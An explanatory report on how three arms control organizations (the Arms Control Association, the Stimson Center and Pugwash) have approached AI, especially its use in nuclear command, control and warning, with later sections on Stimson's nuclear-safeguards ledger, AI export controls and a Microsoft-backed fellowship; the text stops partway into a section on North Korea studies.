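# AI work at small arms control organizations: the Arms Control Association, the Stimson Center and Pugwash

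## Three organizations, and what AI has to do with nuclear weapons

The Arms Control Association, the Stimson Center and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are nongovernmental organizations that grew out of worry about nuclear war. The first two work in Washington, and Pugwash is international. Since about 2018 they have also worked on artificial intelligence, mostly because nuclear-armed states have begun to use it in or near the systems that warn of an attack and transmit launch orders. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) "are now integral" to his command's mission. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, quoted that testimony in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026). New START, the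 last treaty capping the US and Russian arsenals, had expired earlier that year.

### The organizations

The Arms Control Association began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and became independent the next year. Its founders included former senior military figures, according to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. It is a membership organization that openly pursues a policy aim, which it describes as promoting public understanding of, and support for, effective arms control. Its main product is a journal, *Arms Control Today*, and its staff also brief the press and provide commentary to journalists and scholars. It aims to reach policymakers, reporters and the interested public. A typical item is Klare's (2025) news report, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, which gives the vote counts on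 two UN resolutions, the US delegation's stated reason for opposing one of them, and the background a congressional aide would need to follow the dispute.

Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded the Stimson Center in 1989, when, in their words on its website, "familiar policy prescriptions were increasingly irrelevant". Bloomfield, a later chairman of its board, described the original as a small security studies institute focused on the dangers of nuclear weapons. It has since taken on other subjects, including peacekeeping. Stimson is a think tank and mainly produces research, but its founders wanted that research to lead to practical measures. For years Krepon travelled to India and Pakistan with proposals for preventing a war that neither government intended, and the center hosted Indian, Pakistani and sometimes Chinese officers, diplomats and officials as fellows. It also ran a briefing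 series for congressional staff. Stimson says its work promoted risk-reduction measures that India and Pakistan later adopted, though it is unclear from its account how much it influenced the two governments.

Pugwash works mainly through meetings. It grew out of the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955 on the danger of nuclear war, and since 1957 it has brought together scientists, scholars and current and former policymakers from different countries. It has no formal membership, and participants attend in a personal capacity, so an official or a weapons scientist can try out an idea privately without committing a government to it. Pugwash also publishes, but it tries to reach governments chiefly through the people who attend its meetings. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, its founder. Its small US arm, US Pugwash, is easily confused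 with the international body, which does most of Pugwash's work on AI.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list its functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and command execution. NC3 is easier to understand as a chain that runs from a sensor to a missile crew.

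Satellites and radars detect launches and also monitor other states' forces day to day. AI can help with this monitoring by identifying weapon types and patterns of deployment in satellite pictures. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes this use. It also describes using AI to predict which piece of equipment is about to fail so that crews can replace it in time.

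Computers then turn the sensor data into a warning. In older systems, software applies fixed rules to identify a ballistic missile's launch and trajectory, then passes the result to human operators, who validate it. Newer tools merge data from many sources. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and nobody saw all of it together.

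Next, officers have to assess whether the warning is real. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and set off a false alarm. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on nuclear and cyber risk, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for an attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Only someone able to look outside the sensor data could catch the error. This is a thought experiment about a system nobody has described in public, but it shows why more data feeds, or better ways to merge them, would not have helped. Other tools might also be used at this step. Mishra and Reiner mention language software that scans diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of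 escalation, and statistical models that assign probabilities to threats.

If the warning holds up, staff give the leader options. Much of the planning can happen long before any crisis. A planner may use AI to find the best flight path for a cruise missile and still have weeks to check the answer. Kimball worries about the same kind of software being used during an attack, when leaders with little time could receive a menu of "adaptive targeting" countermoves devised by algorithms. Lin similarly rates preplanned target selection as less risky than real-time selection because people have time to review it.

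The decision itself rests with the national leader or leaders in every known arrangement, and Lin finds no serious proposal to hand it to a computer. AI can still affect the decision by changing what the leader has been told and how many minutes remain. Karim (2026), *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, told a meeting of anti-nuclear campaigners in New York in November 2026 that the speed of AI could compress decision times and leave fewer chances to de-escalate. Fausto acknowledged that AI might also identify threats more accurately. Lin likewise says that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, which might give a leader more time to think, or it could produce more false indications of attack.

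The last step is the launch order, which a leader sends down a human chain of command rather than directly to a missile. The people in that chain are supposed to make sure that a properly authorized order reaches the launchers and that no other order does. Lin thinks AI could strengthen human control here. Software could help recognize authorized people, for instance by the way they walk, or flag worrying items in the records of those who handle nuclear weapons so that a human reviewer looks at them sooner.

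Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is already in service. Lin wrote in 2025 that no one outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner write as if many narrow tools are already in use, but Pathfinder is the only nuclear warning tool they name. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs, so by their definition AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. Mennesson and Harjani reserve the term for systems trained on large datasets. The distinction matters because an engineer can trace a rule-based program from input to output, while the millions of numbers inside an advanced machine-learning model do not translate into rules a person can follow. Machine-learning models also have no data from a real nuclear missile attack on the scale these systems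 exist to detect, because none has happened. A model may therefore do well in simulations and still fail in a real attack.

AI can also raise the danger of nuclear war when it is used outside NC3. States keep nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. Lin argues that if AI and better sensors made them easier to find, an adversary might be more tempted to strike first. He also imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the side that lost them could interpret the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

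### Four terms

Most of the AI uses along the chain are *decision support*, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. Pathfinder, for example, assembles a picture for its operators, who make the judgment.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Suppose warning software reports an attack with 98 percent confidence, but a radar station detects nothing. An officer who dismisses the radar report because the software seems more authoritative shows automation bias. The risk grows under time pressure, which is normal in nuclear warning.

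The *human in the loop* rule requires that a person, not a machine, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A president who receives a warning and decides whether to retaliate satisfies it. Lin objects that the rule is too easy to satisfy. He describes a fully automated chain that runs from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation for the leader. The leader still makes the decision, but based only on what the AI has supplied.

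*Meaningful human control* is the stricter standard. It requires that the person understand the system, be able to check its output, and have the time and authority to reject it. In the case of the empty sky, the officer would know what kinds of errors the software makes, would have time to telephone the radar station, and could override the software and withdraw the warning. Lin concedes that "meaningful" has no precise definition, but he prefers the phrase because it makes people ask what the human is there to do.

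### What governments have promised

The broadest promise by nuclear-armed states dates from July 2022. In a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. (Kimball places the paper in the UN's First Committee, but Lin cites it with the review conference's document number, so it was more likely submitted to the conference.) The word "informing" is important because it seems to extend the promise to the warnings and assessments that precede a decision. But the three governments did not specify which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough, and even an operator who glances at a screen and clicks "confirm" is involved in some sense.

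On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is valuable mainly because China had not been a party to the 2022 paper. The statement covers only the final decision, so a government could automate the earlier steps of warning, assessment and drafting options without violating it. Neither side explained what "control" requires.

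The US legislation of 2024 is a short section of the annual defense act, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section does not define this phrase, which on its face concerns what happens after the president has decided. For the work that comes before a decision, the section welcomes "considered use" of AI to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, presents it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. That reading is generous, because the provision is a policy statement with no test, reporting duty or penalty attached.

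The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as Resolution 80/23, has the widest reach of the four. In it, member states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", which covers the whole chain. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies for doing this. They defined neither control nor oversight, and the resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves; the three Western powers complained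 that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to NC3; and Pakistan objected that it left out risks arising beyond NC3. The submarine and satellite cases give Pakistan's objection some support.

These votes do not mean that the nuclear-armed states want machines to launch missiles. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States again promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and Russia reported that human judgment plays a decisive role. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). States can easily endorse this principle for the decision itself, but they have not settled how far up the chain it extends or what a person must be able to do at each step. None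 of the four commitments includes a way for one state to check another's compliance, and Lin doubts that any agreement could. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code. Mennesson and Harjani put more hope in continued talks, which the resolution put on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

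That leaves a good deal of work for people outside government, and how much of it an organization can take on depends on its *capacity*, its lasting ability to do AI work. It needs staff time, which means having someone whose job is to keep following the subject from year to year after the conference paper is finished. It needs enough technical knowledge to tell a rule-based warning program from a trained model and to judge an official's claim about either. It needs money to pay for both, and all three organizations are small. It also needs access to experts and officials, which matters more here than in most fields because governments keep the details of NC3 secret. Even a short publication can draw on all four. Longview Philanthropy funded Mishra and Reiner's twelve-page primer, and Mishra and Reiner had a Washington workshop at which to use it. Staff at the AI company Scale AI and the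 head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, commented on the primer.

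## 2018–2023: The Arms Control Association adds AI to its journal and reports

*Arms Control Today* first covered artificial intelligence in articles on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without further orders from a person. Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (October 2016) called for a ban. Docherty's *Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (2018) presented Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over such weapons.

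The association began to cover nuclear command in a series that Michael Klare started in December 2018. Kimball had the idea, and Klare, a visiting fellow at the association who had just left a professorship in peace and security studies, wrote all six articles. The first, *The Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (2018), identified four technologies that seemed closest to military use: AI, autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. It had four paragraphs on AI in general. Klare mentioned that machines might one day have the power to detect a nuclear attack and retaliate, but he expected control efforts to focus on autonomous weapons for the time being.

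His next article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare 2019), appeared in March 2019 and opened with Sea Hunter, an uncrewed 132-foot US Navy vessel that searches for submarines. Most of the article concerned civilians and the laws of war, but Klare also asked what the captain of a nuclear-armed submarine might do if several such vessels were following him. A reader replied the next month, in Arms Control Today's *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), that Klare had left out the "enormous strategic risks" of giving AI a role in command.

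Klare took up that subject a year later. After a June 2019 article on hypersonic missiles and *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes* (Klare 2019) in November, he published *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare 2020) in April 2020. He made a similar case to a general audience that August in *The Pentagon’s Next Project* (Klare 2020), and finished the series in December with *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare 2020). In February 2023, the association published updated versions of all six articles as a single report, Klare's *Assessing the Dangers: Emerging Military Technologies and Nuclear (In)Stability* (2023).

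Around April 2020, the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology* page listed ten items, four of them about AI or autonomous weapons. Counting these four and the pieces already named gives a minimum for how much the journal published on AI each year.

| Year | Pieces on AI or autonomous weapons (minimum) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2: Docherty's remarks, Klare's opening article |
| 2019 | 3: Klare on autonomous weapons, the reader's letter, and a news item on technology firms that apparently dates from late in the year |
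| Turn of 2019–20 | 2: news items on ethical principles for military AI and on deadlocked talks about autonomous weapons |
| 2020 | 2: Klare on nuclear command, Klare's closing article |

Klare wrote four of the nine, including every feature article. Docherty and the letter writer contributed one each, and the three news items have no bylines on the page. The true totals are probably higher, and the count stops at the end of 2020. Even so, Klare did most of the association's early analysis of AI in nuclear command while also covering three other technologies.

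### From speed to automation to error

Klare concedes at the start of ‘Skynet’ Revisited that no Pentagon plan resembles Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the film *The Terminator*. He expects a person to keep the final say over a launch, but he thinks machines will do most of the work of judging an enemy's intentions and narrowing the possible responses. He argues that faster weapons leave less time between warning and decision, which makes automation attractive, and that automation brings errors of its own.

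Klare begins by saying that the US warning system was developed around long-range missiles, which gave leaders as much as 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Newer missiles, he writes, might arrive in as little as five. But these times apply to missiles fired from different distances. At 5,000 kilometers an hour, roughly where Klare puts the hypersonic threshold, a missile covers only a little over 400 kilometers in five minutes, so its target would be regional, such as an air-defense radar or a command post near the fighting. A missile from another continent still takes about as long as it did before because, as Klare notes in the 2023 report, every intercontinental missile already flies at hypersonic speed.

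A regional strike could still lead to a decision about using nuclear weapons because of what James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls "entanglement". The major powers use some of the same radars and communications links for their conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on those links carries the same danger as an attack on shared satellites, especially if the incoming missile could carry either kind of warhead. Klare cites no case of a government mistaking a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Russia fired the Kinzhal, a missile that can carry either kind, at Ukraine in March 2022. Two months later the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no "game-changing effects", according to Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its experience is a poor test of Klare's fear. He also says that cyberattacks are even faster, but gives no timings.

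Klare has more evidence that militaries want to automate, most of it about conventional forces. The Pentagon was building Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network to gather data from many sensors, condense them for commanders and eventually recommend which weapon to use. In a September 2020 test of part of it, software interpreted sensor data, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2020 that NC3 would "operate in significant elements of JADC2", although some parts would stay separate. Admiral Chas Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2022 that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

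In 2020 Klare concluded from Hyten's remarks that, in a future crisis, data from a conventional battle would flow automatically into nuclear warning computers and might raise the alert level. In 2023 he said only that this was possible. The later wording is closer to what the officers had said, since neither officer described a particular data feed.

The money proves less. The Trump administration asked for $7 billion for NC3 in fiscal year 2021, and the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of modernizing it at $77 billion over ten years. But much of the stated purpose was to replace obsolete equipment and protect against cyberattack. Klare acknowledged in 2020 that neither the budget documents nor the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which proposed the overhaul, named more automation as a specific objective. (In the 2023 report he writes that the review did name it, but his next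 sentence explains why it did not, so a "not" has probably dropped out.)

The clearest call to automate the launch decision came in a 2019 commentary by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, separate from the Pentagon's plans. They argued that attacks had become so fast that the United States might need an AI system with predetermined responses, one that "detects, decides, and directs" its nuclear forces. Klare uses their commentary to show where time pressure can lead. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was otherwise enthusiastic about military AI, responded to the idea by saying, "No. We do not." A reply in War on the Rocks, the website that had published the proposal, called it "a recipe for disaster".

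Klare's best historical example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built because its leaders feared that a US first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. If Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and received no signals from Moscow, it would alert launch officers, who had authority to fire without further instructions. Fear of a sudden attack did push the Soviet government toward automation, though the system still relied on people to launch the missiles.

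This reasoning has a gap, because short warning makes speed essential only if waiting is dangerous. A country whose missile submarines will survive a first strike can wait, find out what happened and then decide. Klare's article on autonomous weapons suggests that this safety could disappear if drones became able to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. He treats this as a separate route to nuclear war, but his argument about the pull of automation depends on it. This ability was also conjectural. Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew, which showed that it could navigate but not that it could find a submarine trying to hide.

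Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that, as of September 2025, he still saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he thought it would almost certainly spread into neighboring systems. Six months later, the commander of US nuclear forces called AI integral to his command's mission. Klare seems to have been right about the direction, at least in the United States, but neither statement shows that short warning times were the cause.

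### New ways to err

Klare's best-supported claim, at least for AI in general, is that automation adds new kinds of error. His 2019 article cites an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly labeled a turtle as a rifle. ‘Skynet’ Revisited adds that trained systems can pick up biases from their data and that skilled opponents can deceive or hack them. Klare also argues that software cannot judge context. A sudden movement of enemy troops might be preparation for an attack or a routine rotation, and an analyst who has followed the past month's politics has some basis for deciding which.

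His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received an electronic warning of a US missile attack in September 1983. Petrov waited, then told his superiors he thought it was a computer error, which it was. Klare writes that machines "are not capable of such doubts or hesitations". This is too strong, because engineers can build software that reports low confidence or waits for a second sensor. But the case does show that a person with some time and some independence from the warning system can catch its mistakes. That fits Klare's account of the Cold War, in which the "cushion of time" kept many false warnings from becoming a catastrophe. If he is right, automation is most dangerous when there is also no time to check it.

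On automation bias, Klare cites a 2018 RAND study's prediction that commanders would probably come to treat an AI system's suggestions as equal to or better than those of human advisers. He also gives the hypothetical case of a president who accepts a computer's advice to retaliate. *Strangelove redux* (2019), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists report on Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, had better evidence. It described a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the experimenters that there had been corroborating signs when there had been none. Nuclear officers might not behave the same way, since their training and procedures differ from those of pilots, but if they did, asking them later whether they had checked the warning would not reveal the problem.

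The most speculative part is the "flash war", an idea Klare credits to Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security. On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by about ten percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Klare imagines Chinese, Russian and US warning systems doing something similar, with each side's computers classifying the other's precautions as preparations to attack. A flash war would require computers with permission to raise alert levels or prepare missiles, as the trading programs had permission to trade, and Klare does not show that any country had given its computers this power. He reasonably introduces the scenario only as something "it is possible to imagine".

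### The case that AI could prevent mistakes

Some analysts argued that AI could improve nuclear warning rather than worsen it, by helping commanders handle large amounts of sensor data and tell false alarms from real attacks. These are serious advantages. People cause false alarms too, as they did with a misplaced training tape in 1979.

Klare reported this view more fully at first than later. In 2018 he wrote that AI could conceivably "bolster nuclear stability" by giving leaders better intelligence and reducing misperception. In 2020 he noted advocates' claim that AI could distinguish false warnings from genuine ones. He left both points out of the corresponding chapters of the 2023 report, where he mentions that AI could help sort data and choose responses but not that it could help catch errors. He explains in the preface that he wanted to correct a public debate tilted toward the benefits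 of new weapons. Even so, leaving out the best opposing argument was a mistake in a primer for policymakers, who were likely to hear it from the military.

Klare's answer was that engineers have no real nuclear attack with which to train or test warning software. He quotes analysts at the Center for a New American Security who made this point in 2019. It is a strong reason not to trust software to confirm an attack, but a weaker objection to software that looks for known kinds of false alarm, because some of those occurred during the Cold War.

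Automation bias is a better reply to the claim about false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers wrongly pass on one in a hundred, so that on average 0.1 reach the leader. A better system produces only two, but officers have learned to trust it and pass on one in ten, so 0.2 reach the leader, twice as many as before. With other numbers, the better system would send fewer false alarms to the leader. Settling the matter would require testing the officers and the software together, and Klare did not propose such a test. In 2025, Shanahan accepted that AI could improve early warning but judged that the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweighed the benefits.

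### What the 2023 report recommended

Klare did not think one treaty could cover such different technologies. He proposed a "framework strategy", a series of steps from the easiest to the hardest. He came up with some of the steps himself and took the rest mainly from Acton, Scharre and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body that reported in 2021.

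| Recommendation | Could someone carry it out as written? |
|---|---|
| Educate officials and the public, including through hearings in Congress | Yes for the hearings; the rest is a general aim |
| Hold unofficial meetings of Chinese, Russian and US experts, later including people with government ties | Yes |
| Declare publicly that only humans may authorize nuclear use | Yes |
| Put tripwires or "circuit breakers" into automated systems so that they cannot escalate a conflict without a person's approval | Not yet; Klare gives neither the trigger nor its place in the system |
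| Separate nuclear from conventional command systems | Partly; the aim is clear, but it would need a large engineering plan |
| Resume US–Russian stability talks, start US–Chinese ones, and write a common dictionary of terms | Yes, if the governments are willing |
| Pledge jointly not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Yes, though outsiders could not verify it |
| Ban cyber and missile attacks on nuclear command systems, and prevent drone swarms from attacking missile submarines and mobile missiles | Partly; the targets are clear, the means of enforcement are not |
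| Place "strict limitations" on automated decision support, with humans in ultimate control | No; Klare does not say what the limits would be |

The expert meetings were the most practical of these. Pugwash had already held one on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in December 2019, with several dozen participants from different countries, and Klare offered it as a model for other organizations. The cyber pledge was also well defined. Acton argued that it could work without inspectors because a country that broke it would risk detection and a response in kind. This argument is less plausible for intrusions that are hard to detect.

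The public declaration was easy to make, and the United States, Britain and France had already promised most of its content in July 2022. Klare's chapter on nuclear command, published seven months later, repeats the advisory commission's 2021 request for a declaration without mentioning that promise. Klare could have updated the request by asking the three governments which actions they counted as critical to a nuclear decision.

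Separating nuclear from conventional command would have addressed the danger of entanglement more directly than anything else on the list. It also conflicted with the Pentagon's plans, as Hyten and Richard had described them. Klare does not estimate the cost or say which links should be separated first, so a congressional aide who liked the idea would have had little to put into a bill.

Klare's most direct recommendation about AI is his vaguest. He wanted strict limits on decision-support systems that can "inform or initiate major battlefield decisions", but almost any military software informs decisions, including a program that merges radar tracks. The one requirement he names is ultimate human control, which is little more than the human in the loop rule that Lin found too easy to satisfy. To get closer to meaningful human control, Klare would have needed to say how long an officer must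 have to check a warning, or which independent source the officer must consult.

In the December 2020 version, Klare put official stability talks ahead of measures that each country could take alone, and he hoped the incoming Biden administration would revive the talks. In the 2023 version he put those measures first. Biden had suspended the dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and there was no date for resuming it.

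### The workshops and a second report

While Klare was revising his articles, the association also brought in other specialists. Between March 2021 and December 2022 it held five online workshops on emerging technologies, one of them devoted to AI, as part of a European Leadership Network project funded by the German foreign ministry. Each workshop drew 12 to 20 former officials, policy analysts and technical experts from various countries, who first discussed what a technology could do and then how to limit its risks. Herbert Lin was one of three advisers to the project.

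Shannon Bugos, a senior policy analyst at the association, turned the discussions into a report published in May 2023. She added drones and anti-satellite weapons to Klare's four technologies and grouped the dangers of all six into four kinds: a faster pace of conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. The human role could shrink, she wrote, as overwhelmed leaders handed AI one task after another, beginning with collecting data and perhaps ending with carrying out the response. Her argument is close to Klare's, but she gave more room to doubts, acknowledging that better surveillance could help stabilize a conflict and that some experts thought the effects of the new weapons were exaggerated.

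Bugos also gave a rough timetable for her proposals. She thought that within five years governments could set up crisis communication channels, agree on definitions and norms, make unilateral declarations and adopt confidence-building measures. More formal arrangements between countries might take ten years or longer. The timetable helps officials decide where to begin. Readers will find it harder to tell how much expert support each proposal had, because the workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it.

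## Stimson from 2018 to 2026: AI in existing programmes

One author wrote most of the Arms Control Association's early work on AI, and he returned repeatedly to nuclear command. The Stimson Center's work was spread across its specialists on nuclear safeguards, trade controls, Korea and cyber policy, who each took up AI when it became relevant to their own subject. Outsiders did some of the most original research. Most of this work concerns how governments and companies should manage AI in general, or what one country is doing with it. Stimson's staff appear to have written very little about AI in nuclear weapons systems, and the clearest statement on the subject is a short passage in a 2025 memo.

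### A ledger for nuclear material

In its most technical project of these years, Stimson helped build a technology as well as writing about it. The project did not use AI, but Cindy Vestergaard, who ran it, later led the center's work on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

Vestergaard is a political scientist who had worked on arms control at Canada's foreign ministry. She directed Stimson's Nuclear Safeguards program from 2016 to 2022 and a program called Blockchain in Practice from 2018 to 2022, according to her Stimson Center staff biography, *Cindy Vestergaard*. Safeguards are technical measures to verify that a country uses its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each country keeps accounts of its material and lets international inspectors check them. Regulators often do this accounting on outdated systems. *Better Than a Floppy* (Vestergaard 2019) proposed distributed ledger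 technology, the record-keeping method behind bitcoin, as a possible improvement.

A distributed ledger is a record that several parties hold in identical copies. Each new batch of entries includes a short code calculated from the previous batch. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and the other copies still show the original. Suppose a power plant records shipping 20 spent fuel assemblies and the storage site records receiving 19. If the sites keep separate databases, the regulator may not notice the difference until somebody compares their reports. On a shared ledger, software can flag it as soon as both entries are in.

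Stimson built a prototype called SLAFKA with Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, and the University of New South Wales. The partners demonstrated it in Helsinki on 10 March 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020). The name is short for "shared ledger SAFKA", after the central database that Finland already used. The partners used Hyperledger Fabric, a framework that limits membership and controls what each user may see, as the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes. Nuclear accounts are confidential, so an open ledger like bitcoin's, which anyone may read, was unsuitable. Vestergaard and her co-authors discussed SLAFKA and a second prototype, MATCH, in a 2022 article based on research funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation.

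The prototype showed that the idea could work as software. Whether a regulator needs it is less clear. A ledger reveals tampering with an entry, but not whether the entry was true to begin with. If an operator reports 19 assemblies and hides a twentieth, the ledger protects a false record, and an inspector still has to count the assemblies. Finland also had a central database run by a regulator that its plants had to deal with anyway. A shared ledger is more useful when the parties do not trust any one of them to keep the records, as might happen between countries. Stimson also worked with outside partners on a study of whether the people who run safeguards would accept the technology, which suggests that it saw acceptance as a separate problem from engineering.

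### Early work on military AI and exports

Stimson's first work on military AI was a workshop it organized around 2019 with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a US foundation, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The participants were experts from UN member states, industry, universities and research institutions. The workshop led to the Stanley Center's publication *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. Brian Finlay, Stimson's president, signed the foreword with an official from each of the other two organizations. They stressed the presence of technology firms, which they thought were becoming more important to discussions of security, and hoped the project would be a starting point for fuller talks.

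The mix of diplomats and engineers was useful because few people both build military AI and negotiate about it. A workshop also costs much less than keeping a technical team. But it leaves the sponsor with a record of other people's views, and the sponsor will know no more a year later unless someone keeps working on the subject. Stimson's next substantial piece on AI came from a different specialty.

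In June 2021 Stimson posted *Artificial Intelligence & Strategic Trade Controls* (2021), a report by Scott Jones and others that the Strategic Trade Research Institute had published. Jones and his co-authors used open sources, expert interviews and organized dialogues to examine whether governments should apply export controls to AI. They concluded that export controls alone would not be enough, and wanted governments, exporters, AI developers and universities to cooperate on measures that would reduce the security risks without giving up the benefits.

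AI software is harder to control than nuclear exports. Only a few suppliers make uranium centrifuges, and customs officers can stop a shipment at a port, whereas a researcher can publish an AI method in a journal or send a program abroad in seconds. The report's conclusion was therefore well supported for software. Hardware turned out to be more controllable because the advanced chips used to train AI are physical goods with few makers, and in October 2022 the US government restricted their export. The report's general conclusion still holds, since restricting chips does not recall a model that a company has already released, but the case for export controls was stronger for chips than for the rest of AI.

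### The Microsoft fellowship and AI governance

Stimson's longest-running AI project is a fellowship for outsiders, which its Strategic Foresight Hub hosts in partnership with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft (2024) dates the partnership to 2023. The fellows come from or work on developing countries, and they meet in a series of structured online discussions. According to the Stimson Center, they examine how the benefits and harms of AI differ with social, economic and environmental conditions, and look for technical or regulatory remedies.

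The question matters because a system designed for one country can fail in another for reasons its designers never considered. A program trained mostly on English court records, for instance, may be little help to a Thai judge. The fellows answer the question mainly with essays on places and institutions they know. Topics in the Stimson Center's *Responsible AI Fellowship* publications include the digital transformation of Central Asia, the Thai government's adoption of AI despite poor coordination between agencies, and a feminist critique of AI development in Africa. According to an essay on the judiciary, AI helps courts process cases but threatens ethics and public trust. In fall 2025, fellows attended an AI summit in Abu Dhabi and reported on its themes.

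A foreign official can use these essays to work out what to ask before buying or regulating a system. They are weaker evidence of how often a harm occurs, because expert discussions produce informed judgments and examples but no measurements across countries. None of the listed publications is about nuclear weapons.

Both sides call the arrangement a partnership, without specifying how much Microsoft pays. Microsoft later described the fellowship as one of the ways it seeks feedback from people around the world, and said that such understanding helps it deploy trustworthy and widely useful technology. The fellowship therefore serves partly as user and market research for Microsoft.

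Stimson's public event listings describe its work as "applied research and independent analysis", and its website has a section on ethics and independence. It names Microsoft on the fellowship's page. The fellows have also published criticism of AI, which suggests that the company does not insist on praise. A sponsor can more easily influence which questions come up. If a company that sells AI to governments helps plan a fellowship, the fellows are likely to ask how governments can use it responsibly, and less likely to start with whether governments should buy it or whether a few companies have too much power over the terms. An independent foundation funding the same fellowship would also have its own interests, but it would have less to gain from a particular answer.

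In about April 2025, Stimson also listed an issue brief on international rules for AI among its trade and technology research. According to Stimson, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Nudhara Yusuf, Julian Mueller-Kaler and Juliana Lozano-Jaramillo, proposed fairer AI governance for future generations, building on commitments that governments made at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. Governments agreed there to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Both deal only with non-military AI, so nuclear command is left to the separate and much more contentious talks around Resolution 80/23.

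### 38 North's studies of North Korea

The most original data in Stimson's AI output came from a study that 38 North, its website on North Korea, published in January 2024. Hyuk Kim did the research outside Stimson, as a research fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California.

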